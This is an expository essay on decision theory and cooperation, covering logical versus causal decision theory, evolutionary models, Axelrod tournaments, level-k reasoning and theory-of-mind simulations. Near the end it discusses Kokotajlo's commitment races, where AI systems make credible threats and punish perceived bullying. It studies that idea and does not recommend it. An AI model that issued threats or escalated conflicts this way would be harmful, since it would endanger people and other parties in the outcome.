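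In the first of his two replies, he imagines LDT-Prime, a variant different enough that its choices are not linked to those of the other LDT agents. It would defect and earn as much as the CDT agent here, but more in Newcomb's problem. So the advantage comes from being unlinked to the others, and causal reasoning is only one way to achieve that. An ordinary LDT agent can't get this advantage by deciding to become LDT-Prime, since the other 98 would decide the same.

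The second reply is that the contest treats the two kinds of agent differently. Suppose an LDT agent and a CDT agent each find a $20 bill in the street. Two days ago, a perfect predictor bombed an orphanage if it predicted that the LDT algorithm would choose to pick up the bill. The LDT agent leaves the money, and the CDT agent takes it. A CDT agent considers this a fair test because the predictor has already left and anyone can take the bill, while an LDT agent considers it unfair because the same act has a terrible consequence for one algorithm and none for the other. The tournament is similar because only the LDT contestant has 98 opponents who will mirror its choice.

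Yudkowsky nevertheless concedes that the orphanage case seems enough to refute the general claim about fair problems, and that the tournament seems a fairly natural situation where a CDT agent could earn more. The second concession matters because the tournament requires only a large group of similar agents and an outsider they cannot recognize, whereas the orphanage case requires a predictor that punishes one particular algorithm. Calling the tournament unfair may protect LDT as an account of rational choice, but it does not change the payoffs. Wei Dai's later post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* still lists a population version of the example among unsolved problems.

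### How the shares change

Now suppose that a share x of a large population are correlated reasoners, who all make the same decision, and the rest are causal reasoners. Everyone knows x. Players are paired at random, and each pair plays one round.

If the correlated reasoners cooperate, each earns 2 with probability x and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2x. If they defect, everyone earns 1. They therefore cooperate when x is above 1/2, which is also the threshold for the correlation b, because x plays the same role here.

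When the correlated reasoners cooperate, they average 2x and causal reasoners average 2x + 1, so a causal reasoner always earns 1 more on average, as in Neal's comparison of cooperators and defectors.

| Share of correlated reasoners | Correlated reasoners earn | Causal reasoners earn |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.98 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 60% | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| Below 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If agents leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the correlated reasoners' share shrinks. Starting from 99 percent, it falls below half in eleven generations. The remaining correlated reasoners then defect too, and everyone earns 1. While cooperation lasts, the population's average payoff is 1 + x, where x is the correlated reasoners' share. Each gain in the causal reasoners' share therefore lowers the average payoff, and the causal reasoners also earn less.

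LDT-Prime doesn't help here. Rare LDT-Prime agents would spread at the ordinary LDT agents' expense just as CDT agents do.

Training that rewards an agent for its own payoff might exert a similar pressure. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that the language model Kimi K2.6 became somewhat more favorable to CDT after reinforcement learning in such games. On a benchmark of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT.

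### Recognizing the other player's type

The correlated reasoners earn less because they cannot tell which type of opponent they face. Suppose instead that each player sees a label stating the opponent's type, and each label is correct with probability q, independently of the other label. The correlated reasoners cooperate with opponents labeled "correlated" and defect against those labeled "causal". The causal reasoners always defect.

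When two correlated reasoners meet, each cooperates with probability q. Starting from the mutual-defection payoff of 1, each loses q on average by cooperating and gains 2q from the other's cooperation, which makes 1 + q. Against a causal reasoner, a correlated reasoner cooperates by mistake with probability 1 − q and earns q on average. Its average over the whole population is therefore

x(1 + q) + (1 − x)q = q + x.

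A causal reasoner gains only from mistakes, and averages 1 + 2x(1 − q). The correlated reasoners earn more when

x > (1 − q)/(2q − 1).

At q = 0.9, this means a share above one eighth. If the labels are right two thirds of the time or less, no share is large enough.

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), Topper simulates such a population with 10,000 FDT and CDT agents. They play single rounds with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1, which are three times the running game's payoffs, plus 1, so the thresholds are the same. FDT spread when labels were 90 percent accurate and, as the formula predicts, failed to spread when accuracy was 60 percent or lower. It could invade a mostly CDT population only when the simulation included mutation. The formula suggests this is because a very small group of correlated reasoners earns no more than its neighbors until chance or mutation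 carries it past the threshold.

If correlated reasoners choose whichever shared policy earns them the most at their current share x, they will ignore the labels and cooperate with everyone when x is above q, because most players labeled "causal" are then correlated reasoners with the wrong label. At a share of 95 percent, this policy earns them 1.90, against 1.85 for following the labels, but it also lets causal reasoners free-ride again.

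| Share of correlated reasoners (q = 0.9) | Their best shared policy | They earn | Causal reasoners earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Always defect | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11% | Follow the labels | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 25% | Follow the labels | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 50% | Follow the labels | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 80% | Follow the labels | 1.70 | 1.16 |
| 95% | Always cooperate | 1.90 | 2.90 |

Selection therefore raises the correlated reasoners' share from one eighth to about 90 percent and keeps it there. They could drive out the causal reasoners by continuing to follow the labels, but each would earn slightly less until then. Labels also don't help against a causal reasoner who is reliably mislabeled as correlated. If it always defected, it would be in the same position as the CDT agent in Wei Dai's example.

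### Meeting one's own kind more often

Correlated reasoners can also do well without recognizing anyone if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. Suppose each player meets its own type with probability r and is otherwise matched at random. Cooperating correlated reasoners then earn 2r + 2(1 − r)x, and causal reasoners earn 1 + 2(1 − r)x. The difference is 2r − 1, so the correlated reasoners earn more when r is above 1/2, whatever their share x of the population. Neal accepted that separate groups could produce this effect but denied that it gives any individual a reason to cooperate.

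The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull have a related result about preferences. They introduced an agent called *homo moralis*, which judges a strategy partly by what would happen if others adopted it too. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) defines this agent as maximizing its own expected payoff in an imagined case where each other player switches to its strategy with probability κ. An agent with κ = 0 is ordinarily selfish. κ enters the calculation in the same way as the correlation b, so in the running game the agent cooperates when κ is above 1/2.

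A correlated reasoner believes that the other player's choice is linked to its own, whereas *homo moralis* cares about the imagined case even if no such link exists. Alger and Weibull showed that evolution leads κ to equal the degree to which agents of the same type meet each other. This result bears on both kinds of agent because natural selection acts on behavior and payoffs. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes that under random matching, κ therefore evolves to zero and selfish agents prevail.

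Their model takes the matching process as given. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), agents instead choose their partners, and "parochial efficient" types prevail, roughly those that seek the best joint outcome with their own kind. This holds even when agents can't see each other's preferences directly. In every stable outcome, agents pair up only with others who share their label. Partner choice could therefore provide the sorting that correlated reasoners need, if the labels carry real information.

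### Playing the same opponent again

In a repeated match, the opponent's own moves reveal what kind of player it is. Suppose that the correlated reasoners cooperate in the first round and then play tit for tat, that the other players always defect, and that a match lasts n rounds on average, where n = 1/(1 − δ). The expected totals for a match are:

- 2n for each of two correlated reasoners;
- n − 1 for a correlated reasoner against a defector;
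- n + 2 for a defector against a correlated reasoner;
- n for each of two defectors.

The defector still beats every correlated reasoner it meets, but only by the 3 points it gains in the first round. It then gives up the rewards of cooperation for the rest of the match. Averaging over the population, correlated reasoners earn more when

x > 1/(n − 1).

At δ = 0.9, matches last ten rounds on average and the required share is one ninth. If matches in Wei Dai's tournament were that long, the LDT agents would average 19.9 per match and a permanent defector 12. At δ = 1/2 or below, no share is enough.

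However, a patient CDT agent would cooperate with such opponents from the start rather than defect permanently, earning 20 per match like everyone else. Punishment therefore removes both the free rider's advantage and any difference between the two types in cooperation or earnings, so selection favors neither.

When the last round is known, CDT agents regain a small relative advantage. Suppose that everyone cooperates for the first 99 rounds of a 100-round match, and that correlated reasoners make up more than half of the population. In the last round the correlated reasoners cooperate and the CDT agents defect, as they would in a single-round game. The correlated reasoners earn 198 + 2x, while the CDT agents earn 199 + 2x. The CDT agents' advantage is still 1, but that is now only about half a percent of the total. It would still accumulate over many generations if nothing else distinguished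 the two types.

### Why no strategy stays on top

These calculations include only a few strategies. A real population can produce new ones by mutation or experiment, and a strategy that does well now may fail against the new ones.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, explain how a cooperative population can collapse. Suppose everyone plays tit for tat in long matches of uncertain length. A permanent defector can't invade directly, because it gains only in the first round of each match. But unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as their neighbors, since nobody defects, so their share can grow by chance. Once unconditional cooperators are common enough, permanent defectors can exploit them and take over. In the running game with ten-round matches, the threshold is four ninths of the population.

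Cooperation can also emerge in a population of permanent defectors. A suspicious version of tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent, always defects in this population and earns the same as everyone else. If its share grows by chance, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds can invade. The invading strategy loses 1 in the first round, but then the suspicious players start cooperating with it.

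García and van Veelen call these sequences indirect invasions, because a harmless newcomer makes it possible for a strategy to enter that could not have entered alone. They show theoretically that when the continuation probability is high enough, no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can resist every such sequence. Selection should therefore cause a population to move back and forth between cooperation and defection.

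Their simulations show these cycles. The populations began with permanent defectors. In each generation, random pairs played matches with a continuation probability of 0.75, and players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Mutations could add, remove or alter a strategy's internal states, with no fixed limit on its complexity. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 percent of the shifts away from an equilibrium when the population was above 500, and up to 100 percent when it was 1,000.

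García and van Veelen conclude that smarter strategies would not escape the cycles. The level of cooperation depends more on which new strategies mutation tends to produce. Their result covers every deterministic rule for choosing a move from the history of a match, so it applies to an LDT agent that follows such a rule, but not to agents that read each other's code or revise their policy as the population changes.

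Reading code does not obviously solve the problem. PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators, so they cannot spread among PrudentBots. But FairBot earns 2 against PrudentBot, the same as PrudentBots earn against each other, so its share can grow by chance. Once FairBots have replaced the PrudentBots, unconditional cooperators can spread, and defectors can follow.

### How rankings depend on the field

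In computer tournaments too, a program's score depends on which other programs enter, even though no evolution is involved. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit for tat won both, even though it can never outscore its opponent in a match. It won by earning good scores with many opponents, while programs that beat their opponents often did so in matches where both scored badly.

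In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code running again for all 63 strategies from the second tournament. They kept Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and played five matches per pair, with lengths from 63 to 308 rounds. They ran the tournament 25,000 times, rather than once as Axelrod did, to average out the effect of strategies that choose moves at random.

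Tit for tat won 63 percent of the runs. Another 31 percent went to a strategy by Otto Borufsen that resembles tit for tat but tries to break out of cycles of retaliation, and switches to defection if its opponent seems random or very uncooperative. Axelrod's result was therefore the most likely one, but with different random numbers, another strategy won more than a third of the time.

Programs in this field cooperated on an unusually high 75 percent of moves on average. Many entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament and had designed their programs to cooperate with it. Even in this field, more cooperation did not always mean a higher score. Danny Champion's program cooperated 95 percent of the time, more than any other in the top fifteen, but came twelfth, while Paul Harrington's came fifth with 80 percent.

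Knight and colleagues then varied the field in three ways:

- **A few extra entrants.** They added every possible set of one to four strategies from a library of 209 newer ones, which made almost 79 million tournaments. Tit for tat won 85 percent of those with one newcomer, 72 percent with two, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four.
- **All the newer strategies at once.** In a field of 272, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place. Most of the strategies above it had learned to play through automated training. They cooperated with each other and exploited weaker opponents. The winner cooperated 76 percent of the time, compared with an average of 63 percent.
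- **Random errors.** When 1 percent of moves came out as the opposite of what the player intended, average cooperation among the original 63 fell to 65 percent. The new winner cooperated 61 percent of the time and tit for tat 70 percent. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat.

In a blog post with the same title (2025), Knight argues that tit for tat's success with a few newcomers doesn't show its strength, because the original field happened to suit it, and that generalizing from that field "is a mistake". The larger tournament supports this reading, though its field is also a particular collection, and the trained strategies might do worse against opponents unlike those they trained on. Knight and colleagues also point out that the comparison with errors is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, since many would have designed their programs differently had they expected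 errors.

### Simulations with labeled decision theories

None of Axelrod's entrants submitted a decision theory, and a program's moves don't reveal whether its author reasoned causally. A direct test would run repeated matches between agents that explicitly compute their choices using FDT, EDT or CDT. No published simulation appears to do this.

Topper's simulation comes closest, but its agents play single rounds and none of them uses EDT. Leaving out EDT matters little in that setting because EDT and FDT agents with the same information about their opponents would usually choose alike. They could choose differently in repeated play if the link between the players is purely statistical.

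Two other projects supply parts of what such a test would need. *Implementing Decision Theory* describes Python code that computes what CDT, EDT and UDT agents do in individual problems, including a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. It could provide the agents, but it has no population or repeated matches. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* has a tournament format inspired by Axelrod's work and FDT. Participants write their strategies in ordinary language, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays them against one another. In each game, one player divides a sum of money after reading the other's strategy. But participants can write any rule they like, so a high score would not show which decision theory produced it.

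## What reasoning depth means, and why more of it can end cooperation

Two agents with the same decision theory can differ in how deeply they reason about each other. In a game with a known last round, this difference alone can change how long they cooperate and how much each earns. The effect depends on how reasoning depth is defined.

### Five measures that share a name

Researchers use reasoning depth, or a similar phrase, for at least five quantities.

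| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Level k | Best responses stacked on top of some starting behavior |
| Order of theory of mind | Beliefs about beliefs that an agent models |
| Steps of planning | The agent's own future moves that it searches through |
| Length of proof or simulation | The longest proof a program looks for, or the number of nested simulations |
| Amount of deliberation | Time, words or computation spent before choosing |

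More reasoning depth can raise or lower payoffs, depending on which of these measures is used. Two FairBots each earn 1 if their proof searches are too short and 2 if they are long enough. A third step of planning raised one player's average from 1 to 2. But extra levels of reasoning can make cooperation break down earlier.

An agent's order of theory of mind describes what it is able to model, while its level describes what it does, which also depends on whom it expects to meet. A level-1 player expects an opponent with no beliefs. A level-2 player expects an opponent who has a belief about how the level-2 player will act, so it needs first-order theory of mind, and a level-3 player needs second-order. An agent capable of fourth-order reasoning will still play like a level-1 player if it thinks that everyone else moves at random. An agent can also predict its opponent without any levels,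 for example by counting how often the opponent has made each move, a method that *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces back to the beginnings of game theory.

The level inferred from a player's choices can also differ from the amount of deliberation measured in its reasoning. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, had language models from 2024 play a guessing game. Two players each name a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two thirds of the average wins. The researchers scored a guess of 50 as level 0 and each further multiplication by two thirds as one more level. They also had the models count the nested viewpoints in their written reasoning. GPT-4o scored 3.69 by its guesses and 2.27 by its explanations, while Claude 3.5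 Haiku scored 1.28 and 2.17. GPT-4o therefore seemed almost three times as deep as Haiku when measured by guesses, but barely deeper when measured by explanations.

The guess-based score is odd in this game because with two players the lower number always wins. One step of correct reasoning therefore leads to 0, which the formula would count as infinitely deep reasoning. About 36 percent of the human professionals in an earlier experiment chose 0, but none of the models did.

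### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

Both models start with level-0 players, who don't reason about anyone. The usual assumption is that they choose at random, with equal probability for every option. Everyone else plays a best response to what they believe about the others, and the models differ only in that belief:

- In the **level-k model**, a level-k player is certain that its opponent is at level k − 1.
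- In the **cognitive hierarchy model**, a player who takes k steps believes that its opponents take anywhere from 0 to k − 1 steps, and knows the relative sizes of these groups. If f(h) is the true share of people who take h steps, the player believes the share is f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k − 1)) for h below k, and zero for k and above.

In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), Camerer, Ho and Chong introduced a version in which f(k), the share of people who take k steps of reasoning, follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ)τ^k/k!, where τ is the average number of steps. They chose this distribution because each further step requires more working memory, so the share of people who take it should fall off faster and faster.

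The main example is the guessing game with many players. Level-0 guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses about 33. A level-2 player in the level-k model expects everyone else to guess 33 and so guesses about 22. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, a two-step player expects 40 percent of the others to average 50 and 60 percent to guess 33, and so guesses about 27. Experimental groups typically average between 20 and 35 the first time they play. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, and groups get close to it after playing several times.

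Across 24 data sets from this game, the median estimate of τ was 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 fit results from nearly 100 games of various kinds, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a reasonable default. A τ of 1.5 implies that about 22 percent of people take no steps, 33 percent take one, 25 percent take two and 19 percent take more. The estimate describes how people play an unfamiliar game, not a fixed limit on what they can do.

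### A ten-round game

Suppose two players know they will play the running game for exactly ten rounds. A level-0 player plays tit for tat in every round. A level-1 player best responds to level 0 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. A level-2 player best responds to level 1 by starting to defect in the ninth round. In general, a level-k player plays tit for tat until k rounds are left and then defects in all of them.

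When a level-k player meets anyone at a lower level, both cooperate for 10 − k rounds. The deeper player then earns 3 for the first defection and 1 in each of the last k − 1 rounds:

2(10 − k) + 3 + (k − 1) = 22 − k.

The shallower player gets 0 instead of 3 in that round, for a total of 19 − k. Two players at the same level k start defecting in the same round and get 2(10 − k) + k = 20 − k each. The table gives the row player's total.

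| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 0** | 20 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 9 |
| **Level 1** | 21 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 9 |
| **Level 2** | 20 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| **Level 3** | 19 | 19 | 19 | 17 | 9 |
| **Level 10** | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 |

A player earns more by reasoning one level deeper than the opponent. Two level-1 players earn 19 each. If one moves up to level 2, that player earns 20 and the other earns 17. If both move up, they earn 18 each. These are the running game's payoffs plus 17, so choosing between neighboring levels is itself a prisoner's dilemma. The same is true at every level up to 10, where both players defect throughout and earn 10 each.

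Going too deep is also a mistake. Against tit for tat, a level-2 player earns 20 and a level-1 player earns 21, because the level-2 player gives up a round of cooperation to pre-empt a defection that tit for tat would not have made. Each further level lowers the payoff by another point, down to 12 for level 10. The loss comes from the player's wrong belief about its opponent, not from its ability to reason. A player who could reason ten levels deep but knew that it faced tit for tat would defect only in the last round.

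### The opponent who is always one step behind

Players at each level believe their opponent is exactly one level lower. When two level-2 players meet, each expects to earn 20, but both get 18. Neither considers that the other might have reasoned the same way. If they did, each would want to move up to level 3, and then to level 4. Level 10 is the only level at which a player's strategy is a best response to itself, and it is also where backward induction ends.

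The ladder's predictions also depend on how level-0 players behave. If they choose at random in every round, as the standard models assume, nothing a level-1 player does affects their later moves. Level-1 players therefore defect from the first round, as does everyone above them, so levels beyond the first make no difference. Camerer and colleagues call random play a placeholder assumption that later work could relax. Tit for tat seems a more natural starting point for a game in which many people begin by cooperating.

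If the lowest-level players use tit for tat, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts much less defection than the level-k model. Suppose a player expects no opponent to defect for more than the last m rounds. Defecting for the last m + 1 rounds instead of the last m gains the player 1 against opponents who defect for exactly m rounds and loses 1 against those who defect for fewer. This raises the player's expected payoff only if more than half of the expected opponents defect for exactly m rounds.

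At τ = 1.5, a two-step player thinks that 60 percent of its opponents will defect in the last round, so it defects in the last two. A three-step player thinks that only 31 percent will defect in the last two, so it doesn't start any earlier. Even for players who take a very large number of steps, this share never goes above 44 percent. The unravelling therefore stops at two rounds, however deeply anyone thinks. Players who take no steps earn 18.0 on average, those who take one earn 18.6, and those who take two or more earn 19.1. Taking up to two steps therefore raises a player's own payoff, but everyone would earn 20 if nobody took any.

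People seem to stop short of full unravelling. *Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) describes experiments by Selten and Stoecker in which pairs playing ten-round games usually cooperated for the first six rounds and began defecting only in the last four. Once one player had defected, both almost always defected until the end. Limited depth would explain this pattern, but so would the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which fully rational players cooperate until near the end. Heller cites later work suggesting that limited foresight is the main cause.

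### Two players who know they reason alike

Level-k players do not benefit from being copies of each other. Two copies of a level-2 player still earn 18 each, because each is certain that the other is at level 1. The level-k model in effect sets the correlation b to zero.

Suppose the two players learn that they are equals. If they are causal reasoners and their rationality is common knowledge, backward induction applies and they earn 10 each, less than the 18 they earned by mistake. If they are correlated reasoners, each treats its choice of how many rounds to defect as also determining the other's choice. Defecting together for the last m rounds gives each player 20 − m, so the best m is zero, and they earn 20 each. Cooperation doesn't unravel because players who are bound to choose alike cannot defect one round before each other.

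If the players are similar but not identical, let b be the probability that the other player switches to the same m. Adding a round of defection then changes a player's payoff by −1 with probability b and by +1 otherwise, an average of 1 − 2b. So cooperation to the end is stable if b is above 1/2, the same threshold as in a single round.

When the link is weaker, with b between 1/11 and 1/2, no single value of m is stable. If b is below 1/2, a player at any m below 10 gains by defecting for one more round. But at m = 10, a player who switches to full cooperation gains 10 if the other follows and loses only 1 if not, so switching raises the player's expected payoff if b is above 1/11. This is another example of what Kundu and colleagues found in their three-option game, that players with a moderate link might have good reason to leave every arrangement they could settle on.

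Camerer and colleagues considered letting players recognize others who take the same number of reasoning steps. They rejected this partly because it would restore the consistency between beliefs and behavior that they wanted to avoid, and partly because it fit five datasets less well. This version isn't a test of correlated reasoning, because it concerned what players believe about others at their own level, not whether their choices are linked.

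### Which levels survive selection

In most models, evolution or competition does not produce ever deeper reasoners, although we might expect it to if reasoning one step deeper than the opponent always earns a higher payoff.

Stahl's *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (a 1991 working paper, published as a journal article in 1993) mixes "dumb" players, who each use one fixed strategy, with a hierarchy of smart ones. A player of smartness n can anticipate what everyone less smart will do. Each type then grows in proportion to its payoff. In games where repeatedly eliminating bad strategies leaves only one, the dumb players who use that strategy do exactly as well as the smart ones, and both survive. As Stahl puts it, "being right is just as good as being smart". In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player that always defects does as well as one that anticipates its opponent's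 move.

If there is an upper limit on smartness, the dumb players never die out. If smartness carries a penalty that keeps rising with its level, n, types above some finite level disappear.

The result depends on everyone playing one fixed game. Stahl expects smart players to do better than dumb ones when the game varies, though he thinks dumb players who could tell the games apart would catch up. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014) studied a world in which new games keep arriving. They argue that players who know what their opponents want then have an advantage over players who must learn each game by repetition. Their argument supports having some theory of mind but doesn't extend to having more levels of it.

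Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, put the cognitive hierarchy model itself under selection and found that the outcome depends on the game:

- In coordination games, where each option is the best reply to itself, everyone above level 0 makes the same choice. Level 0 dies out, and the other levels keep their relative shares.
- In games like Hawk-Dove, where it pays to do the opposite of what most others do, several levels coexist, and no population with only one level is stable.
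- In games where the best reply is always slightly more cunning than the opponent's strategy, only the deepest levels survive, provided that nobody can see anyone else's level.

Even level-0 players can survive in some games. In one of Mohlin's examples, 15 out of every 19 members of the stable population choose at random. The other four pick the best reply to random play, which earns 8 against one option but nothing against itself. Random players do better against these four than the four do against each other.

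The ten-round game is close to the third kind, since the best reply to a player who defects in the last m rounds is to defect in the last m + 1. In such games, depth can lose its advantage once players can see each other's level. Mohlin assumes that a deeper player sees a shallower one's level but not the reverse, and that equals recognize each other and play an equilibrium. Under these rules, two level-3 players in the ten-round game would earn 10 each. If a level-3 player met a level-1 player instead, it would see that its opponent planned to cooperate through round nine, and would wait until round nine to defect. The level-1 player would then earn 17 and the level-3 player 20. Rare level-1 players would therefore do well in a population of deep reasoners.

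Mohlin calculates the resulting mix for the Traveler's Dilemma. In this game, two players each name a sum and both receive the lower one, then the player who named more pays a bonus to the player who named less. With four levels and claims between 0 and 7, the stable population is 24 percent level 1, 13 percent level 2 and 64 percent level 3. The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), uses the level-k model and also finds that lower types coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions.

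Heller found a similar advantage in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In his model, the game has a random length, and a player with foresight k learns when it will end only once k rounds are left. Each player has a probability p of seeing the other's foresight. If p is neither too low nor too high, a mix of players who look one step ahead and players who look three steps ahead can be stable.

One-step players cooperate until the last round, so they lose a point whenever a three-step opponent defects in the round before it. But a three-step player who recognizes another three-step player defects one round earlier still, which never happens to a player known to look only one step ahead. If p is too low, recognition is too rare to matter, and if it is too high, players compete to look further ahead and defect earlier.

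Whether Heller's conditions can hold also depends on the size of the gains from cooperation. When cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 4, and foresight is free, the conditions hold for p between 4/9 and 3/4. At p = 0.6, about 44 percent of the population would look one step ahead. In the running game, where cooperating gives the other player only 2, no value of p satisfies the conditions. The result therefore shows that shallow reasoners can survive in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it does not show that they will survive in the running game.

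Shallow reasoning may also survive for reasons unrelated to whether others can see it. In *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) modeled the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game or letting the stakes grow. Strategies with limited reasoning flourished, provided that players sometimes made reasoning mistakes and were tempted by the higher gains from waiting.

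### Committing before thinking

In the models with visible levels, the shallow player benefits because the deeper one predicts it and adapts. A player who could think further might therefore prefer not to, or might commit to a plan first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could become a general problem for agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. Such agents give in to credible threats and make threats when they expect others to give in. In Chicken, for example, two drivers head toward each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

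An agent that works out its opponent's commitment before making its own choice puts itself in the second position, regardless of who committed first in time. This can happen in a repeated game too. Suppose one patient player commits to the lopsided arrangement from the folk theorem, in which it gets 2.4 per round and the other gets 1.2, and to defecting forever if refused. An opponent who predicts this accepts, because it gets 1.2 by accepting and about 1 by refusing. An opponent who commits to demanding 2.4 for itself without predicting this ends up in permanent defection with the first player, and each gets 1 per round instead of the 2 that both could have had.

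Logical decision theory does not automatically avoid the race. Kokotajlo compares adopting an updateless policy to making many commitments at once. No real agent can work out every consequence beforehand, so it has to decide how long to think before adopting one. The difficulty arises between agents who differ, since exact copies will make the same commitment and can choose the best shared one.

One possible defense is to accept unfair terms only some of the time. If the opponent accepts the lopsided split with probability q and otherwise both defect forever, the player demanding it averages 2.4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 1.4q. This is less than the fair payoff of 2 if q is below 5/7. An opponent that accepts slightly less often than that makes the demand unprofitable. If a player makes the demand anyway, the opponent averages about 1.14, compared with 1.20 for always accepting.

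The defense works as a deterrent only against players who take it into account before they commit. It also requires some agreement about what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying heavily but use different standards for dividing gains, so each regards the other's reasonable request as an attack. Partial acceptance would make such a clash less destructive but would not prevent it.

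Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would see the danger and choose better commitments. He replies that the race gives them a reason to commit before they have thought enough to choose well. Costly threats are fairly rare among people, but he thinks software could make binding promises more easily and might have less reason to worry about its reputation. He is not certain that the problem is big.

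A later post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), proposed that an agent not simulate its opponent until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now defends only the weaker claim that, if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the solution could keep the overlap from escalating into disaster.

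## Simulations that vary the order of theory of mind

A level-k player is certain of its opponent's level and never revises that belief. In a repeated game, an agent can do better by inferring from its opponent's moves how deeply the opponent reasons. Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij, at the University of Groningen, built simulated agents that do this. The researchers set the highest order of theory of mind each agent can use, so they can measure how one more order affects the payoffs of both the agent and the other player.

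### How the agents predict each other

The basic design comes from de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* An order-0 agent predicts its opponent from past behavior alone. It assigns a probability to each possible move, raises the probability of the move the opponent just made, and plays the best response. A learning speed between 0 and 1 sets how much each observation changes the probabilities. For example, if the agent gave paper a 30 percent chance in rock-paper-scissors and the opponent then plays paper, a learning speed of 0.6 raises the chance to 72 percent. At a speed of 0 the probabilities never change, and at a speed of 1 they depend only on the last round.

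A higher-order agent also works out what it would do if it had seen what the opponent has seen, and predicts that the opponent will do the same. The table shows the results when both players have mostly played paper so far.

| Order | What the agent expects the opponent to play | What the agent plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Paper, as before | Scissors |
| 1 | Scissors, to beat the agent's usual paper | Rock |
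| 2 | Rock, to beat the scissors it expects from the agent | Paper |
| 3 | Paper, to beat the rock it expects from the agent | Scissors |

An agent can use every order up to its maximum but doesn't know which one fits its opponent, so it keeps a confidence weight between 0 and 1 for each order above zero. Suppose an order-1 agent's memory gives a 50 percent chance of rock, 30 percent of paper and 20 percent of scissors, but its first-order reasoning predicts paper. With a confidence of 0.9, its combined estimate is 5 percent rock, 93 percent paper and 2 percent scissors, so it plays scissors. An order-0 agent with the same memory would play paper.

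A correct prediction moves the weight toward 1 and a wrong one moves it toward 0. At a learning speed of 0.6, a weight of 0.9 becomes 0.96 after a correct prediction and 0.36 after a wrong one. The weight on second-order reasoning rises only if first-order reasoning failed to make the same correct prediction, and likewise for higher orders, so the agents favor the lowest order of reasoning that predicts correctly. In the competitive games all weights start at 0, so every agent begins by playing like an order-0 agent.

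### Competitive games

De Weerd and colleagues first tested the agents in four games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Three were versions of rock-paper-scissors, played in matches of 20 games. The fourth was Limited Bidding, in which each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and uses one per round, and the higher token wins. Those matches lasted 50 games. In each pairing, one agent could reason one order higher than the other. Scores ran from −1 to 1, where 0 meant the players did equally well.

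In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, order-1 agents beat order-0 agents on average whenever their learning speed was above 0.1, and won almost every game when both players learned quickly. Order-2 agents did nearly as well against order-1 agents. Order-3 agents had only a small advantage over order-2 agents and could lose to slow-learning ones. When order-4 agents played order-3 agents, the faster learner usually won.

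With only three moves available, an order-3 agent's prediction often coincides with one from a lower order, as it does in the table. To test whether this explains the small gain, de Weerd and colleagues tried a version with five moves, each beaten by exactly one other, but the advantage of order 3 remained small. Limited Bidding showed the same pattern. Order-2 agents scored 0.13 less against order-1 agents than order-1 agents did against order-0 agents. Order-3 agents averaged above 0.1 only against opponents that never learned, and order-4 agents gained nothing over order 3.

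The gains shrink because an order-2 agent becomes hard to predict when it meets an order-3 agent:

1. Both start out playing like order-0 agents, so both find that first-order predictions work and switch to first-order play.
2. Second-order predictions now work, so both move up again.
3. The order-2 agent can't model an opponent that plays at order 2. All its predictions fail, and it drifts back to order-0 play.
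4. The order-3 agent tries to exploit this with first-order play, which the order-2 agent recognizes and counters.

The order-3 agent is therefore always adjusting to an opponent that keeps changing its strategy. This explanation depends on how these particular agents revise their confidence, so it does not imply a general limit on how many orders of theory of mind are useful.

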